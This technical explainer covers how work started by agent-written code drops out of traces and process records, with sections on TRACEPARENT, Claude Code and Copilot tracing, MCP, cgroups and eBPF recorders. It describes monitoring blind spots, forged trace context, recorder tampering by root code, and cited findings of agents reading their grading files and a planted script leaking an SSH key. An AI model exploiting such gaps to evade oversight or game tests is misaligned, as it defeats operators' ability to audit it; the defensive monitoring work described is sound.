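# Lineage gaps when AI agents write and run their own code

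## What lineage is and how software records it

Lineage is the record of which session, tool call or process caused a piece of work to start. Operators of large web services have kept such records for years, because a single click on a shopping site can start dozens of programs on as many machines. When a program fails, the operators need to find out which request it was handling. This is harder with AI agents, because an agent can write and run its own program, starting work that no developer planned or prepared for tracing.

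In a typical agent, the language model only produces text. A program around the model, the harness, sends it prompts and carries out the actions it asks for. Each of these actions, such as running a shell command or writing a file, is a tool call. The code that the agent writes runs in a sandbox, which is a container or virtual machine. A session is one run of the agent, under one ID, including everything done on the agent's behalf. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes the company's hosted agent service, divides the system in much the same way, but uses "session" to mean the log of the run.

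### An example: refresh.py

Suppose that a company asks an agent to refresh a dataset of supplier prices. The agent writes a script, refresh.py, and has the harness run it with one tool call. The script does four things:

- It starts a worker subprocess, a second program on the same machine, to clean the old rows.
- It fetches a supplier's web page with a new HTTP client, one that the script creates for itself.
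- It leaves a small script behind and schedules it to run every night.
- It starts a cloud machine for the heavy computation, using a key that it found in the sandbox's environment variables.

Then refresh.py prints "done" and exits. The harness has sent one command and received one word of output. Meanwhile, the cloud machine is still accruing charges, the nightly script is scheduled to run later, and the worker may or may not have finished.

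An agent could write this script without malice or even a mistake, and a human engineer in a hurry might write the same one. The key in the environment is also realistic, since Anthropic's first design ran code generated by its model Claude in the same container as credentials. The company later moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach.

### Traces, spans and trace context

Distributed tracing is already a good way to record lineage when all the programs involved cooperate. *Trace Context* (2021), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, defines a distributed trace as the set of events that a single logical operation triggers across the components of an application.

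A trace consists of spans, each of which describes one operation and records its name, start time and end time. According to *Traces*, part of the documentation for OpenTelemetry, the most widely used open-source tracing toolkit, each span also has its own span ID and a trace ID that it shares with every other span in the trace. A span's parent ID is the span ID of the operation that started it, and the root span has no parent. OpenTelemetry acknowledges that a span looks much like a structured log entry. The difference is mostly the parent ID, which lets a program rebuild the whole tree of operations from records that came from different processes, machines or data centers.

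Take something the agent does before it writes refresh.py. It looks up the dataset's description, through a tool in the harness that calls the company's catalogue service. Both the harness and the catalogue have instrumentation, meaning code in or attached to a program that reads trace context, passes it on and reports what the program did. The result, slightly simplified, is this trace:

```
trace 4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736

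invoke_agent                span 53995c3f42cd8ad8   parent: none
└─ execute_tool             span 00f067aa0ba902b7   parent: 53995c3f42cd8ad8
   └─ GET /datasets/prices  span b7ad6b7169203331   parent: 00f067aa0ba902b7
```

The names `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool` come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a naming scheme with the status "Development". The scheme also defines `gen_ai.conversation.id`, an attribute for the session's ID that instrumentation should attach to the agent's span when the ID is available.

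The catalogue service runs on a different machine and has no access to the harness's memory. It can only name the right parent if the harness sends the identifiers along with the request. These identifiers, passed from caller to callee so that both appear in one trace, are the trace context. Over HTTP they travel in a header called traceparent:

```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
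```

Hyphens separate its four fields, all of them in hexadecimal.

| Field | Value | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 00 | 1 byte | The version of the header format |
| Trace ID | 4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736 | 16 bytes | The trace as a whole |
| Parent span ID | 00f067aa0ba902b7 | 8 bytes | The caller's current span |
| Flags | 01 | 1 byte | Eight on/off bits, of which version 00 uses only the last |

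The parent field holds the caller's own span ID, which is a "parent" only from the receiver's point of view. If either ID is all zeros, the header is invalid and the receiver must ignore it.

In version 00 the one working flag is "sampled". A 1 in the last bit means that the caller may have recorded trace data for this request, and a 0 means that it did not. Many operators record only a fraction of their traffic, because recording everything becomes too expensive under load, and W3C warns that recording a subset of requests produces broken traces. For lineage this is a real limitation. With the flags at 00 the identifiers still pass correctly from program to program, but the parent span they point to may exist in no database. (W3C has since drafted a version with a second flag, for randomly generated trace IDs. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) listed that version as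 a Candidate Recommendation, short of a finished standard.)

The header has no field for the session ID, so an investigator who finds this trace ID in the catalogue's records has to look up the harness's span with the same trace ID and read the session ID there. An operator could also put the session ID in OpenTelemetry's baggage, which can carry arbitrary key-value pairs between services.

OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* calls the two halves of the handover inject and extract. For the catalogue lookup they work as follows.

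1. The harness opens the execute_tool span. Just before the request leaves, its instrumentation injects the context: it writes the trace ID and the ID of that span into the traceparent header.
2. The catalogue's instrumentation extracts the context, which means that it finds the header, checks it and reads out the two IDs.
3. The catalogue opens its own span, b7ad6b7169203331, with the trace ID it received and with 00f067aa0ba902b7 as the parent.
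4. If the catalogue now has to query a third service, it injects a header of its own, with the same trace ID but with its own span ID in the parent position:

```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

The trace ID stays constant along the whole route while the parent field changes at every hop.

Instrumentation libraries usually do all this automatically, but somebody has to install them, and each hop depends on them. Red Hat's 2026 guide to tracing agent systems gives an example from code that people wrote with tracing in mind. Versions 0.2 and 0.3 of Llama Stack, a server that runs models and manages their tool calls, did not automatically pass the context on to external tool servers, so Red Hat's developers had to inject the header by hand.

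If no trace header arrives, the W3C standard has the receiver generate a new trace ID. This makes sense for a web service, because many outside requests do start new work. But it also means that a lost header produces no error. The orphaned work appears as the root of a new, well-formed trace and looks the same as work that a person started deliberately. A trace can also show a false parent. OpenTelemetry warns that outsiders can send forged trace headers, so a header from an untrusted caller doesn't prove parentage.

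### Logs, identities and transcripts

The morning after the refresh, an engineer notices an unfamiliar machine on the company's cloud bill. There is plenty of information about the machine, and this section explains what each piece is useful for.

The cloud provider's log accurately records the time, the type of machine and the key that authorized the request. The key belongs to the data team, so the request's identity, meaning whose authority it used, is clear. But six people and any number of agent sessions may use that key. It is a raw credential, which code can use directly and which does not identify the session using it.

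The transcript records what the model said and requested. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, from which a whole run can be reconstructed. Since the model wrote refresh.py through a tool call, the log contains the full text of the script, including the line that starts a machine. But the log records only what passed through the harness, and the script returned only "done", so the engineer can't tell from it whether Python ever reached that line, or whether the machine it started is the one on the bill.

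*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) is a system that combines agents' reports with observations from the operating system. Wong and Chen state that a shell command in an agent's trace does not prove that the corresponding process ran, and that a process connecting to a network address does not by itself show which agent action led to the connection.

Lineage for the machine on the bill would be a chain of records showing that a particular session made a tool call, the tool call started the refresh.py process, the process sent a request to the cloud provider, and that request started the machine. A log, an identity and a transcript can each supply material for the chain, but the links themselves are a separate kind of fact. OpenTelemetry's software can write trace and span IDs into ordinary log entries, and a log that has them does carry lineage.

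"Caused" has a narrow meaning in lineage records. *Agent libOS* (2026), a proposed runtime layer for agents, keeps a "structural lineage" from the model call through tools and system calls to the resources they touched, and it explicitly makes no claim about semantic causation. A structural record can show that a tool call started a process. Even a complete chain of process IDs would not show whether the model made that tool call because the user wanted it or because of a sentence planted on a web page.

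### Lineage gaps

A lineage gap is a point where work continues but no record connects it to what caused it. A gap can exist even when every event was logged. In the example, the harness may log the tool call, the operating system may log the refresh.py process, and the cloud provider does log the request. If the provider's entry shares no identifier with the other two, the engineer can't use the logs to connect the request to the process or the tool call.

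*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job that an agent schedules and the system runs an hour later. Unless something tracks the files that link the scheduling to the later run, the program and its network connection appear as isolated system events, and more logging of the same sort would only add more of them.

Matching records by time is unreliable when two sessions with the same key are busy in the same minute, because the timestamps fit both equally well. When a single agent is working, it may well be right to infer that the session's run of refresh.py at 14:06 led to the machine starting at 14:07. Wong and Chen regard joining records by timestamp as unsafe under concurrency. They argue that for accountability a false attribution can do more damage than an explicit "unknown", since it can blame one agent for what another did. A false attribution can also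 end an investigation that an "unknown" would have kept open.

Ordinary tracing assumes that somebody instrumented the program before it ran, and refresh.py breaks that assumption. Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025) make a related point in *Taming Uncertainty via Automation*, that watching an agent goes beyond classical tracing because code the agent generates at runtime also drives execution. The worker, the page fetch, the nightly script and the cloud machine can each drop out of the session's trace for a different reason. The remedies that do not depend on the script are process records kept outside the code, causal labels on files, egress proxies, and session tags on credentials and machines.

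### The two questions

People use a lineage record either to trace an action back to the session that caused it or to find what a session has caused. The engineer with the cloud bill needs the first, while an operator who has just cancelled the agent's session needs the second, to see what the session started that is still running.

Both questions rely on the same links, but the operator's requires more information. To trace the machine back to its session, the engineer needs only one unbroken chain and can ignore everything else the agent did. The operator needs every branch and must also know the current state of each, because a record that a process started does not show whether it is still running.

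Gaps also affect the engineer and the operator differently. An engineer who runs into one usually has a machine but no session to trace it to, and so can see that something is missing. The operator has a list of what a session started. If the list includes the worker and the nightly script but omits the cloud machine, it looks the same as the list for a session that never started one, so the operator has no particular reason to keep searching.

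## Why code written by an agent drops out of the trace

The catalogue lookup appeared in the session's trace because both ends of the call had instrumentation, and refresh.py has none. For a program to appear in its caller's trace, together with whatever it starts, four things have to happen:

1. Delivery: the trace context reaches the program, in a header, an environment variable or some other carrier.
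2. Reading: the program finds the context and uses it as the parent of its own spans.
3. Forwarding: the program passes the context on to whatever it starts or calls.
4. Reporting: the program sends its spans to a collector, a server that gathers spans from many programs.

To appear in the trace, a program must receive the trace context, read it and report its own span. If it does all this but doesn't forward the context, the work that comes after it is missing from the trace. If it forwards the context without reporting its own span, the next service's span has the right trace ID, but its parent ID matches no stored span. An engineer can still use that trace ID to find the session.

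### Passing context to a process

A new process receives no HTTP headers. It does receive environment variables, which are named text values that a parent process gives its child at startup. By default the child gives them to its own children in turn. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers*, a specification with Release Candidate status in October 2026, covers this route for batch systems, automated builds and command-line tools. The variable has the same value as the traceparent header:

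```
TRACEPARENT=00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-c1d5e8a90b7f3624-01
```

Typically the parent program copies its own environment, writes its current span's context into a variable in the copy, and starts the child with that copy. The child reads the variable once, at startup. A parent with several children makes a separate copy for each, because the children may belong to different spans.

OpenTelemetry also standardizes the variable's name so that different programs use the same one. Letters become uppercase, and any character other than a letter, digit or underscore becomes an underscore. For example, `x-b3-traceid`, a key from an older tracing format, becomes `X_B3_TRACEID`. A library must not look up the original spelling, but on Windows, where lookups can ignore case, it may still find a lowercase `traceparent`.

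The OpenTelemetry specification forbids its language libraries to start child processes as part of propagation, so the application has to take the context from the library and pass it to whatever function starts the process. Some packages do this for their users. For example, callr, which runs R code in a separate R process, sets TRACEPARENT for the subprocess, and its startup hook reads the variable there. This works because callr both starts the process and controls what runs there first. A harness that runs an arbitrary command can set the variable, but it doesn't control whether the command reads it.

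OpenTelemetry warns against putting sensitive information in these variables. All code in a process can generally read them, and on many systems so can other processes or users with the right permissions. This is a particular concern on machines shared by several customers. A trace ID reveals little by itself, but the variables also carry baggage, and an operator who adds a customer's name to the baggage exposes it to every program the script runs.

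The TRACEPARENT variable can be forged, just as a trace header can, because a process sets the environment of its children. For example, refresh.py could start the worker with an invented value or one from another session.

### Testing refresh.py

If the harness doesn't set TRACEPARENT when it runs refresh.py, all three parts of the script fail at delivery. The table below shows what happens to each part if the harness does set it, with the first failure marked in each row.

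| Part of refresh.py | Delivery | Reading | Forwarding | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker subprocess | Yes, by inheritance | **No** | By inheritance only | No |
| Page fetch with a new HTTP client | Yes, inside refresh.py | **No** | No | No |
| Nightly script | **No** | No | No | No |

The worker receives TRACEPARENT even though refresh.py never read it, because Python passes the whole environment to a subprocess unless the script overrides this. If the worker were instrumented, its span would appear directly under the tool call. The trace would omit refresh.py, but the lineage would be good enough for most purposes. However, the agent wrote the worker too, and nothing in it reads the variable.

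TRACEPARENT may also fail to reach the worker. If a script gives its subprocess an explicit list of environment variables, that list usually replaces the inherited ones, including TRACEPARENT. Programmers make this mistake because conventions differ. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents, the `env` option adds to the inherited environment in Python but replaces it in TypeScript.

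The HTTP client runs inside the refresh.py process, where the context is already available, but again nothing reads it. Even if the model had included a few lines to read TRACEPARENT and open a span, the page fetch could still drop out of the trace at forwarding, because an HTTP client doesn't copy environment variables into headers. Instrumentation has to wrap the client and add the header, and developers write those wrappers for particular libraries.

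The same problem affects scripts that people write. GitLab's *W3C Trace Context (TRACEPARENT) Propagation to CI Jobs*, a planning document from the code-hosting company, concerns the scripts in automated build and test jobs. At the time of the plan, those scripts received no TRACEPARENT, and a plain `curl` command sent no trace header. GitLab proposed to supply the variable, but the script would still have to forward it by hand:

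```
curl -H "traceparent: $TRACEPARENT" https://supplier.example/prices
```

When a script omits this, the external service starts a new trace. GitLab lists that outcome among the plan's failure modes and proposes better documentation and templates for people who write scripts.

The `curl` line can preserve lineage even though it skips both reading and reporting. A receiving service with instrumentation would record the tool call as its parent, and the engineer could follow that link even though `curl` has no span of its own. This works between a company's own services but not for the supplier's website, because the company can't see the supplier's traces. The company has to record the page fetch on its own side of the connection.

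The nightly script drops out of the trace earliest. A scheduler starts it hours after refresh.py has exited and gives it the scheduler's environment, which never contained TRACEPARENT. Instrumenting only this script would produce a new trace every night with no link to the session.

### Claude Code: a parent but no collector

A harness such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can solve only part of this problem, and the program it runs has to do the rest. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation as of November 2026, Claude Code's tracing is in beta and off by default. To turn it on, an operator has to set two switches and choose an exporter, the component that sends spans to a collector.

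With tracing on, each user prompt starts a root span, and model requests and tool calls appear beneath it. If refresh.py reported a span, it would fit in here:

```
claude_code.interaction
└─ claude_code.tool
   ├─ claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user   (waiting for permission)
   └─ claude_code.tool.execution         (TRACEPARENT names this span)
      └─ refresh.py                      (only if it reports)
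```

Claude Code gives every Bash and PowerShell command a TRACEPARENT variable with the context of the execution span, so any subprocess that reads it can put its spans in the right place in the trace. Claude Code's own spans leave out tool inputs by default, so an engineer can see that a Bash command ran and for how long, but not that the command was refresh.py.

Claude Code does not pass environment variables whose names begin with `OTEL_` to the subprocesses it starts, including Bash commands. These variables hold the collector's address and any headers needed to log in to it, so an instrumented child process can have the correct parent ID and still have nowhere to send its spans. Anthropic advises setting the variables directly in the command. For refresh.py, the model would need the collector's address and would have to include it in the command.

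A second copy of Claude Code can drop out of the trace in this way when the agent starts it through Bash with `claude -p`, the non-interactive form of the program. The second copy receives and reads TRACEPARENT. But if the operator turned tracing on through environment variables and no settings file repeats the configuration, the second copy has no exporter, so its spans are not exported.

A good argument for withholding the settings is that a collector credential inside the sandbox would let any code there send spans, including false ones. For cloud sessions, Anthropic advises administrators not to put a collector token in an environment's variables, because anyone who uses the environment can read them. An operator could instead run a local collector that accepts spans from the sandbox without a credential and forwards them. This would let refresh.py send spans but would not prevent it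 from sending false ones.

In Claude Code, the setting `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` redirects model requests to another address, such as a company's own gateway. With a custom address, Claude Code by default stops adding trace headers to its model requests and to its HTTP requests to tool servers, because some proxies reject headers they don't recognize. It also stops setting `TRACEPARENT` for subprocesses, which Anthropic says is "for consistency", although that variable is never sent to the proxy. A company that installs a gateway to monitor its agents more closely can therefore lose the link to their subprocesses unless it sets `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT=1`.

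If TRACEPARENT is already set when Claude Code starts, non-interactive runs and runs through the Agent SDK use it, so the agent's work appears inside the calling application's trace. Interactive sessions ignore it. Anthropic's reason is that a container or build system may have left a value in the environment, and a session that picked it up would join an unrelated trace. Anthropic's choice of a gap over a possible false parent seems right. A generated script that reads TRACEPARENT has no such protection against a leftover value.

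Even the harness's own spans can go missing. According to Anthropic's guide to the Agent SDK, Claude Code sends traces every five seconds by default, a failed export raises no error in the application, and killing the process loses any unsent traces. An operator who kills a runaway session may therefore lose the record of its last few seconds.

### GitHub Copilot: a collector but no parent

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, has the opposite gap when a developer opens a session in VS Code's terminal, which runs as a separate process. According to VS Code's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry*, the editor's Copilot extension passes the session the setting that turns on tracing and the collector's address, but the session's traces appear as independent roots with no link to the extension's traces.

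This comparison covers the agent's own process, not the commands it runs. GitHub's *Command-line commands* lists one span per tool call, with telemetry again off by default. A call that runs refresh.py gets one span, however many processes the script starts.

Copilot's gap is easier to notice than Claude Code's because the spans reach the collector, but it is harder to repair afterwards. The engineer has a complete trace with no parent and would have to match it to a session by time or some other clue. With Claude Code, the child process may produce no visible spans, but any service it forwarded the context to will have stored the right trace ID.

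### What the Model Context Protocol covers

Some of an agent's calls do carry trace context reliably. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for a harness to call tools on other servers. To use a tool, the harness sends a message called `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. Cole (2025), in *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions*, set down where trace context belongs in this message, and the proposal now has the status "Final". The context goes in `_meta`, a field for metadata. If the catalogue lookup ran over MCP, the message would look like this, slightly shortened:

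```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_dataset",
    "arguments": {"dataset": "prices"},
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
    }
  }
}
```

Names in `_meta` normally begin with a prefix based on a domain name. Cole made an exception for `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`, because several implementations already used the bare names, and a variant such as `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` would break traces between them. Since the context is part of the message, it also reaches a local tool server that communicates through a pipe, without HTTP headers.

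All this applies to declared tool calls, in which the model requests by name a tool that a server has described to the harness. Google Cloud's *Investigate MCP calls using Trace* shows the convention in use, with `list_log_entries` as an example tool. When an agent reads log entries through that tool, the call can appear in its trace. If refresh.py fetches the same entries by calling Google's logging service directly, perhaps even with the same credential, the harness takes no part in the request. There is then no `tools/call` message and therefore no `_meta` field.

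The Copilot SDK has the same boundary. It passes trace context to the tool handlers that an application's developer registers. In Python, Go and .NET, the SDK automatically restores the context around the handler. In Node.js, the handler receives the context as raw strings, and the developer must restore it from them.

A shell can be a declared tool. If an MCP server offers a tool named `run_python` and the agent uses it to run refresh.py, the server receives the trace context in `_meta`. The server then starts a process to run the script. Unless the server copies the context into TRACEPARENT, the script doesn't receive it, and even then the script has to read that variable. An operator can reduce the problem by offering declared tools for the services that matter most, but agents write code largely for jobs that no existing tool covers.

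### Getting the script to cooperate

One way an operator can try to keep generated code in the trace is to instruct the model. The harness's standing instructions can require every script to read TRACEPARENT, add a traceparent header to each request, and send spans to a given address.

The other is to preload automatic instrumentation, which is tracing code that attaches itself to a program without changes to the source. The operator sets up the sandbox so that an interpreter loads this code before the script runs. Python, for example, imports a module called `sitecustomize` at startup if it finds one on its search path, which the operator can extend with the `PYTHONPATH` variable. The preloaded module then replaces functions in common HTTP libraries with versions that record a span and add the header. Node.js and Java have comparable variables, `NODE_OPTIONS` and `JAVA_TOOL_OPTIONS`. The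 preloaded code must also read `TRACEPARENT` at startup, or its spans will form a separate trace.

Neither method covers everything that an agent might run:

| Case | Telling the model | Preloading |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled binary | Works if the model writes the source and builds tracing in, but not for a downloaded program | Interpreter hooks have no effect |
| New virtual environment | Works if the model installs the tracing packages there | Fails if the packages exist only in the original installation |
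| Cleared environment | Works only if the model can still obtain the context and pass it explicitly | The hook's variable disappears along with TRACEPARENT |
| Another language | Works if a tracing library exists and the model uses it | Needs a separate hook for each interpreter |

A lower-level option for compiled programs on Linux is the `LD_PRELOAD` variable, which makes the system load a chosen library, such as one for tracing, into any program that uses shared libraries. Programs that contain all their own code, including many written in Go, ignore it. `LD_PRELOAD` is also a well-known way to inject hostile code. GitHub's command-line agent blocks commands that assign `LD_*` variables, `BASH_ENV` or `PATH` inline, because these variables can cause arbitrary code to run even in a command that otherwise only reads. The block would stop a model from preloading a tracing library from its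 own command line, so the operator would have to set up the preloading beforehand.

A virtual environment is a private set of Python packages, which an agent might create to install a package without disturbing the rest of the system. `PYTHONPATH` still applies there, so Python finds the hook. But the hook needs the OpenTelemetry packages, and if the operator installed them only in the original Python, the import fails and the script runs untraced. The operator could put those packages on `PYTHONPATH` too, but their versions might conflict with the packages the script uses.

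Clearing a subprocess's environment is good security practice, but it can also remove the trace context. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a setting in Codex, the company's coding agent, that starts subprocesses with an empty or reduced set of variables to avoid leaking secrets. One example lets through only `PATH` and `HOME`. With that policy, `refresh.py` might never have found a cloud key, but it would not have received `TRACEPARENT` either. An administrator can add variables back with fixed values. This works for `PYTHONPATH`, which is the same for every command, but a fixed `TRACEPARENT` would give all the session's commands the same parent.

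OpenTelemetry links to example implementations of environment-variable propagation for .NET, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Swift. Shell script is not on the list, and the agent could just as well have written refresh.py as a few lines of shell around `curl`, which a Python hook would not affect.

Telling the model to add tracing covers more of these cases, since the model can adapt the instrumentation to whatever it is writing, but it has to do so every time. If it leaves the tracing out once, whether by mistake or because of an instruction planted on a web page, the trace won't show the omission. Preloading doesn't rely on the model to add anything and is probably the better choice for a sandbox where most scripts are ordinary Python. But a script can still escape it by accident, for instance by using an HTTP library that the hook doesn't recognize or by starting Python with the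 `-I` option, which makes it ignore `PYTHONPATH`. An operator may well want both methods for the detail they add, but neither supports the claim that a trace lists everything a session did.

The claim that agent-written code usually drops out of the trace is an inference from how the tools work. Tracing is off by default, and even when TRACEPARENT is present, a script needs extra code to use it, which its task doesn't call for. The vendors' documentation explains what each harness passes to a subprocess, but not how many agent-written scripts use it. The dropout rate probably varies a good deal with the model and its instructions. To measure it, an operator would need to count processes using a source other than the trace, because a script without instrumentation leaves no span.

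## Recording processes from outside the code

A program needs the operating system to start another program. The worker in refresh.py reads no trace context and reports no span, but it can't run until the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has created a process for it. A recorder attached to the kernel can therefore log the worker's start, parent, command and end without any instrumentation in the script, a method called process accounting.

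### Fork, exec and exit

A program asks the kernel for something by making a system call. Three kinds of call matter most for lineage:

- **Fork** creates a process. According to the Linux manual's *fork(2)*, the kernel duplicates the process that made the call. The caller is the parent and the duplicate is the child. The POSIX Programmer's Manual's *fork(3)* adds that the child gets a unique process ID, and that its parent ID is the caller's process ID.
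- **Exec** replaces the program inside a process with another one. The process keeps its ID and its parent.
- **Exit** ends the process.

Suppose that the harness runs on the same Linux machine as the agent's commands, as process 4100. When the agent runs refresh.py, the recorder writes these lines:

```
14:06:02.100  fork  4100 → 4212
14:06:02.102  exec  4212   bash -c "python3 refresh.py"
14:06:02.105  exec  4212   python3 refresh.py
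14:06:03.000  fork  4212 → 4220
14:06:03.003  exec  4220   python3 clean_rows.py
14:07:20.000  exit  4212   status 0
```

Process 4212 has two exec lines because bash usually replaces itself with the command instead of starting a child process when it has only one simple command to run.

To build a process tree, the recorder keeps a table with one row per process. A fork adds a row with the child's ID, its parent and the time. An exec adds a command to the existing row, and an exit fills in the end time but leaves the row in place. The six lines above produce this tree:

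```
4100  harness
└─ 4212  bash, then python3 refresh.py    14:06:02 to 14:07:20
   └─ 4220  python3 clean_rows.py         14:06:03, still running
```

An engineer who finds the worker can follow its parents from 4220 to 4212 to 4100. The tree also has no exit line for the worker, so the worker is still running unless the recorder lost an event. The harness could not determine this because it received only the word "done".

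*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) compares records of this kind, extended to files and network connections, with agents' own logs. In one run, an agent checked a bibliography for fabricated citations. Its log showed a single action containing a few lines of Python, while the system calls showed 35 connections to Crossref, a citation database, to look up seven titles. In another example, the agent's log shows a planted script, `sync_cache.sh`, as one successful command, but the system calls show `curl` opening a private SSH key and then connecting to a stranger's server.

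The difference also matters when there is no attacker. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed their tests. Two of the researchers read the system-level report for each combination and flagged 16 for activity unrelated to the task. In six of those, the agent had read the files used to grade it.

### Process IDs and start times

Linux has a limited range of process IDs, so it reuses them after processes exit. Suppose a backup program gets the ID 4212 at 02:00 the next morning and starts a child with the ID 6031. A recorder that looks up parents by ID alone will place the backup under refresh.py, and so under the agent's session.

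To fix this, identify each process by both its ID and its start time. The parent of 6031 is then "4212, started 02:00:00", which doesn't match "4212, started 14:06:02.100". IDs also start again after a reboot, and a container can have its own numbering, so the worker might be process 19 inside the container and 4220 on the host. A record that will be joined with others should also include the machine, the boot and the numbering that the ID comes from.

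Reuse of process IDs can also cause errors inside the recorder. Many recorders keep a table in the kernel that marks process IDs as belonging to an agent. If the recorder fails to delete a mark when the process exits, the next process given that ID inherits the mark. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) built one version with such a table and another that attaches the mark to the kernel's data structure for the process. The kernel discards that structure, and the mark with it, when the process ends.

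Attaching the mark to the process prevents stale marks from persisting, but it was no faster than using the table. On a synthetic workload of 1,000 cycles of starting processes and handling files, it added 1.1% to the running time on an x86 machine, compared with 0.2% for the table, though the variation between rounds was larger than this difference. On an ARM machine, both versions added 3.5%.

### When the parent exits first

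At 14:07:20 refresh.py exits while its worker is still running. The kernel then gives the worker a new parent. Usually this is process 1, the first process on the machine or in the container, but it can be a nearer ancestor that has registered as a "subreaper", a process that adopts orphans. An operator who lists the running processes at 14:08 sees this:

```
PID    PARENT  COMMAND
1      0       init
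4100   1       harness
4220   1       python3 clean_rows.py
```

The listing no longer shows any connection between the worker and the harness. This change of parent, called reparenting, is routine on Linux. Programs meant to keep running in the background are often written to trigger it by starting a child process and exiting immediately.

The fork line from 14:06:03 still lists 4212 as the parent, so a recorder that stored that line has lost nothing. A recorder should save the parent at the fork and never overwrite it with a later value. Cui and colleagues acknowledge a small weakness in how Agent-Warden handles this. It adds another link from child to parent when the child exits, and by then the parent may be a subreaper such as systemd instead of the process that started the child.

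A recorder that only takes a listing every so often is in a much worse position. Wong and Chen measured this with ExecWeave's portable collector, which polls so that it can run on Windows and macOS as well as Linux. They started a child process at a random moment, 30 times for each setting, and counted how often the collector noticed it:

| How long the child was told to sleep | Polling interval | Times noticed, out of 30 |
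|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 20 ms | 18 |
| 5 ms | 500 ms | 0 |
| 50 ms | 100 ms | 21 |
| 250 ms | 500 ms | 13 |
| 500 ms | 500 ms | 30 |

Including startup, a child process told to sleep for 5 ms lasted about 16 ms. If the collector misses a short-lived process in the middle of a chain, it also loses the link between that process's parent and its children. Polling added between 62% and 409% to the median running time of three test workloads that used files and child processes heavily. The 409% increase came from a job that took less than a tenth of a second unobserved, so much of it is probably the fixed time needed to start the collector, but even the longest job, at about four seconds, took 62% longer. Polling makes sense only where an operator can't get events from the kernel.

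### Control groups

Fork records preserve the link to a parent process that has exited, but only if the recorder was running at the time and missed no forks. A Linux control group, or cgroup, is a group of processes that new child processes join automatically, so finding which group a process belongs to doesn't require a record of past forks.

To use one for lineage, the harness, or a helper with the necessary permission, creates a group for the tool call and puts process 4212 in it before any of the agent's code runs. The kernel places every later child in the same group. With the group shown, the listing from 14:08 looks like this:

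```
PID    PARENT  CONTROL GROUP              COMMAND
4100   1       /agents/s-7f3a/harness     harness
4220   1       /agents/s-7f3a/call-12     python3 clean_rows.py
```

Reparenting changed the worker's parent but not its group, because the kernel stores the two in separate fields and updates only the first when a parent exits. If the harness has recorded that `call-12` is the group for the command `python3 refresh.py`, an engineer can trace the running worker directly to the tool call.

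Container software on Linux normally puts each container in its own control group, so an operator who runs each session in its own container can already tell which processes belong to which session. Tracking individual tool calls requires the harness to create a group for each call, but the script doesn't have to do anything.

Membership doesn't replace the process tree. If a tool call starts twenty processes, the group shows that all twenty belong to the call but not which of them started which. Code running as root with write access to the group settings can also move a process to another group, so the sandbox should not have that access. And if the script asks some other service to start a program, for instance a scheduler or the daemon that manages containers, the program begins in that service's group. (Operators mostly know cgroups as a way to limit memory or to kill a set of processes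 at once, and the labelling is a by-product.)

### Where to put the recorder

The Linux audit subsystem is the oldest of the usual choices. The kernel records each system call that matches rules set by an administrator, along with the process ID, the parent ID, the user and the result. A background program, auditd, writes the records to a log. Bühler and colleagues used the subsystem for part of their work. They limited the rules to the agent's user and its process tree, and left out frequent calls that name no file, host or program.

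The newer choice is eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the Linux kernel at chosen points, called hooks. Before the kernel loads an eBPF program, a verifier rejects it unless it can establish, among other things, that the program's control flow is bounded and its memory accesses are valid. The program then runs each time execution reaches its hook. The obvious hooks for process accounting are `sched_process_fork`, `sched_process_exec` and `sched_process_exit`, and Agent-Warden uses all three. An eBPF program can filter events inside the kernel and send only the relevant ones to an ordinary program for storage.

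Older tracing tools such as strace rely on ptrace, the system call that debuggers use. As *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (2026) explains, ptrace is slow because each event takes several switches between the kernel, the traced program and the tracer. An eBPF program avoids most of these switches by running in the kernel.

Audit and eBPF both record what one kernel does, so their coverage depends on the type of sandbox. Containers share the host's kernel, and a recorder on the host captures the processes in all of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel. A recorder on the host captures it as one or a few processes with some disk and network traffic, but doesn't capture the refresh.py process or its worker.

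| Recorder | What it sees | Whether code in the sandbox could alter the record |
|---|---|---|
| Audit or eBPF on the host, agent in a container | Every process in the container | Only by escaping the container, or if the container has broad privileges |
| Audit inside the virtual machine | System calls that match the rules | Yes, with root in the virtual machine |
| eBPF inside the virtual machine | Events at the chosen hooks | Yes, with root in the virtual machine |
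| Host outside the virtual machine | The machine as a whole, its network traffic and its disk | Only by escaping the virtual machine |

A record kept inside the virtual machine is detailed but open to tampering. An ordinary user's code can't interfere with an eBPF program or the audit log, but code that becomes root can stop the recorder or delete its files. Agents often have root in their sandboxes because they need to install packages. Cui and colleagues explicitly assume that the kernel, the eBPF system and the program that loads Agent-Warden are all trustworthy.

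AgentSpy runs the agent and the recorder together in a small virtual machine and copies the records out when the run ends. Until then, code with root access could alter them. Sending each event to the host as it happens would be safer. Code with root access could still block later events or send false ones, but it couldn't remove the events already sent, including the start of whatever process gained root.

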